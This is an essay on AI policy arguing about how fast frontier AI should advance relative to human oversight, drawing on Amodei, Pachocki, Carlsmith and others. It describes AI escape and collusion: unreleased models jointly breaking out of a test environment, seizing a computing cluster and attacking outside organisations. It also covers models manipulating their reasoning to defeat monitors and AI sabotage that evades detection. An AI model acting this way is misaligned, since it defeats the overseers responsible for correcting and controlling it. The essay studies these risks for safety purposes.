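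Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the new rule is hopelessly weak. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and the rule to slowing down to 85, whereas he would stop the car. The illustrative 4% suggests he is roughly right about how little the rule would slow Anthropic today.

Limiting the capability gap would allow faster development as validation improved. When a company validates overseers one after another, the gap peaks at the speed of progress multiplied by twice the validation time, so the highest permissible speed is

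speed = permitted gap / (2 × validation time).

With a permitted gap of 20 points and validation that takes 12 weeks, the company could advance by about 43 points a year. If it cut validation to six weeks, it could advance by about 87. Choosing the gap is difficult because the same gap may be acceptable for one kind of work and reckless for another. In the oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied, the estimated success rate at a 400-point gap ranged from 9% to 52%.

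Reserving decisions for people sets a limit that better AI assistants don't remove. A company might require people to decide when to start a large training run, when to release a model and when to give agents new powers. This fits Pachocki's aim of keeping people involved as AI systems increasingly improve themselves. But it guarantees only that a person decides, and a person who depends entirely on an AI system's summary may not understand the decision.

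Of the three, the validation rule is closest to the purpose of human review, because it makes speed depend on evidence that the oversight works. Reserved decisions are still useful for questions that no test can settle, such as whether a set of safety experiments justifies releasing a model.

### "Slowing down lets oversight catch up"

If oversight depended only on how capable models were, slowing down would merely postpone any shortfall. Pachocki offers some support for this possibility, writing that advances in alignment and monitoring have been closely tied to general progress. For example, OpenAI could monitor models' written reasoning only after it had built models that reason in writing. He also doubts that researchers will soon have a good theory of how models behave in new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

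But oversight also needs things that a better model doesn't automatically supply. People need time to validate assistants, particularly if they have to collect new examples of real faults. Evaluators have to hire staff, and governments have to write rules and learn to enforce them. Chan and colleagues warn that these human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI. Slower development could also give researchers time to understand existing models before they turn to the next one.

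A slowdown can also help if companies move effort from capabilities to oversight. Suppose the company that needs 100 units of oversight and achieves 80 stops improving its models for a year. If it changes nothing else, it still achieves 80. But if it also doubles the AI labour it devotes to oversight, and this raises the oversight achieved by only a quarter, it reaches 100.

Coupling therefore weakens Amodei's argument less than it might seem, provided companies follow his advice to use the time wisely. It weakens Fist and Khan's plan even less, because the plan includes moving resources. However, they would also use some of those resources to spread AI through the economy, which may be valuable but does little to improve oversight of AI research. And people who are good at raising benchmark scores may be less good at judging whether a model is safe.

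Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to the letter's emphasis on oversight, asking how oversight would solve the problem. Better oversight could reveal that a model is dangerous without showing how to make a safe one. Knowing about the danger would still be useful, but only if a company or government were then willing to stop.

How long a slowdown should last depends partly on what is lost by waiting. In an essay on holding back AI capabilities, Carlsmith points out that safe and very capable AI might prevent many deaths and reduce other threats to civilisation. He puts the yearly risk of death for an average person at about 0.75%, and the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. On a simple model, another year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how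 much weight one gives to future generations.

Carlsmith thinks the first few years of a slowdown could easily achieve that. But the result depends on how fast the risk falls, and so on how closely oversight is tied to model capabilities. If oversight improved only when models did, a pause would barely reduce the risk, and it could fail this test even when the danger was very high.

People who agree that more time would help can still disagree widely about how long a slowdown should last. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants a much longer one than Amodei does. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI speeds up their work.

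### "Go faster to get better overseers"

Coupling can also be an argument for speed. If better models are the main source of better oversight, delaying them leaves people with worse oversight tools. This argument holds only if each rise in capability increases oversight capacity proportionally more than it increases the demand for oversight, and nobody has shown that it generally does.

OpenAI's experience points both ways. Pachocki reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may need less oversight for the same work. But he also says that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading its models' reasoning, for three reasons:

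- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and with the use of tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions, which makes it harder to keep the reasoning itself free of pressure to look good.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing their reasoning down at all.

With this method, oversight capacity seems to shrink as AI capability grows. Pachocki hopes to improve the method, partly by training monitors that can also read a model's internal activity, but he expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress. This resembles the original brake argument, except that the scarce resource is justified trust in the monitors.

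Even where greater AI capability adds more to oversight capacity than to the need for it, faster development leaves validated overseers further behind the newest model unless validation also speeds up.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest reason to train much smarter models quickly. Companies and governments may need them to secure computer systems and protect people from other AI, including AI that criminals or hostile states control. That argument could hold even if oversight were falling behind, but defenders would then rely on powerful systems they couldn't check properly. Pachocki warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness.

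A company can get some of the benefit of better overseers without speeding up by letting its safety teams use each new model first. Anthropic's 14-day rule restricts only capabilities research, so its safety researchers can use the model during that time. Two weeks is a short head start, but the idea is good because safety teams can use a new model for oversight before it creates more work to oversee.

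### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith suggests using any limited slowdown when models are in the "sweet spot", capable enough to greatly improve safety but not to overpower humanity given the precautions people take. A pause before AI can do useful safety research leaves most of the work to human researchers, who are few and slow. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who similarly argues that a year's pause at the time of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that six more months might matter a great deal now that agents are speeding up the best alignment researchers.

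Starting a slowdown after useful AI assistants have arrived is a good answer to the worry that slowing down delays better ones. It requires people to get honest, high-quality safety work out of the models, companies to devote enough AI labour to that work, and someone to stop the most advanced developers from moving ahead.

There may be no range of capability in which models can transform safety research but can't yet escape control. Stronger security and monitoring could widen that range by making it harder for a capable model to do damage, and AI could help build both.

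Or the range may exist but be too narrow to use. If it covers 20 points on a scale where the best models gain 100 points a year, developers will pass through it in about ten weeks. If progress becomes twice as fast, they will pass through it in about five.

People might also fail to recognise the sweet spot, because AI capabilities don't all improve at the same rate. Pachocki says that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than others. A model could therefore become dangerous at hacking before it could judge a safety argument well. Carlsmith accepts that different kinds of safety work may have different sweet spots.

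He also sees a problem with waiting, because people may doubt that developers who race towards the danger will slow down at the last moment as promised. An earlier slowdown might make a later one easier by giving companies and governments practice, in which case saving all the restraint for later would be a mistake. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

If the sweet spot exists, AI may already have entered it. Claude agents have done useful alignment research, at least on problems with a clear score. Meanwhile, the precautions meant to contain models have begun to fail. Fist and Khan describe how unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The incident was very far from overpowering humanity, but it is a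 reason not to assume that the safe part of the range will last long.

### What if competitors don't slow down?

The usual objection to all these proposals is that a company or country that slows down alone will lose to one that doesn't. The employees raise this objection in their letter and ask for an international effort because of it. Some unilateral slowdowns are still possible. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But a company with a lead can wait only until its rivals catch up.

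Carlsmith argues that the race may be closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, while in a stag hunt each side prefers to cooperate if it expects the other to. In his example, the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

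As an illustration, we can assign made-up values of 0 to extinction, 100 to a surviving world led by your country, 50 to one led by the rival, and 75 to one in which neither dominates.

| Rival's choice | Value to you of rushing and winning | Value to you of going slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rushes | 50 | 20 |
| Goes slowly | 50 | 67.5 |

Each side does better to rush if its rival rushes and to go slowly if its rival goes slowly. An agreement would be easier to keep, because neither side would gain by breaking it as long as it trusted the other. But this result depends on whether the extra time makes AI safer. If going slowly reduced the risk only to 40%, mutual restraint would be worth 45, and each side would do better to rush even against a cautious rival. On these values, going slowly has to bring the risk below about 33% for restraint to be the better choice. Governments that doubt that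 a slowdown would improve oversight therefore have less reason to agree to one.

Some leaders may also not believe in the danger at all, and Carlsmith acknowledges that they might rush whatever anyone else did.

Within one country, a government can bind all companies at once. The United States has already delayed some releases, and Fortune (2026) reports that export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for several weeks. But slowing automated research would require rules for what companies do with models before release. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about such rules and suggests requiring a neutral body's approval for each major step.

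International rules are harder to enforce. Countries could watch the supply of advanced chips and inspect large data centres, but better algorithms are much easier to hide. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the computing power of a paused leader would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half years. Automated research could shorten these times, though a pause that restricted experiments could lengthen them. Carlsmith concludes that a pause of a few years may be enforceable but that one lasting decades probably isn't.

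To judge whether a country's next model is safe, international inspectors may need to see the methods behind it, and any inspector secretly working for a rival could pass those methods on. The evidence that would reassure inspectors most might also be the most useful to competitors.

Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland replies that a US pause would show China that America was serious about negotiating. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Carlsmith also takes the danger of authoritarian control seriously, and fears that enforcing a global slowdown could concentrate power in one country or coalition. These risks are strong reasons to be careful about how a slowdown works, but weaker reasons not to prepare for one, which is all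 the employees asked for.

### When to slow down

An earlier GovAI proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, calls for developers to pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should do so. But the oversight gap also depends on how well a company can oversee its models, which a capability test doesn't measure. The same model might be acceptable at one company but not at another whose monitors don't work.

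Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automated AI research, several of which measure oversight directly. They don't say what reading should trigger a slowdown, but it is fairly clear which changes would be worrying.

| What a company could measure | Worrying change | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staged sabotage attempts that its oversight systems catch | It falls | The tests may not resemble real work |
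| Defects in AI-generated work, compared at the same level of review | They become more common | Nobody may notice the subtlest defects |
| Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | They become more frequent or severe | Some systems may avoid detection |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | It rises without more oversight | Staff may play it down |
| Actions that AI systems may take without human approval | The list grows | Written rules may differ from practice |
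| Researchers' time spent on oversight | It falls while AI output rises | Hours don't show how good the oversight was |

Chan and colleagues recommend reading the metrics together. They would be especially concerned if AI took a larger part in high-stakes decisions while defects in its work became more common. But a longer list of permitted actions could just mean the models had become more reliable.

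The staged sabotage tests are probably the best early warning, because a company can learn that its monitors are failing before a real model exploits the failure. Many of the other metrics reveal a problem only after it has developed, when there may be little time to respond. The metrics may also change very little just before a large acceleration. If people still do one essential part of the research, automating that part could speed up everything else while barely changing the measured level of automation.

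It would therefore be risky to let development continue at full speed until the numbers looked bad. Companies could instead be required to show good results before each major step, as they would be under Pachocki's mandatory standards. They would need to agree on the required results with outside evaluators in advance, since a company that has just trained a valuable new model has a strong incentive to accept a disappointing score. The evaluators would also have to check the data, because companies that feared regulation could understate how much of their research they had automated.
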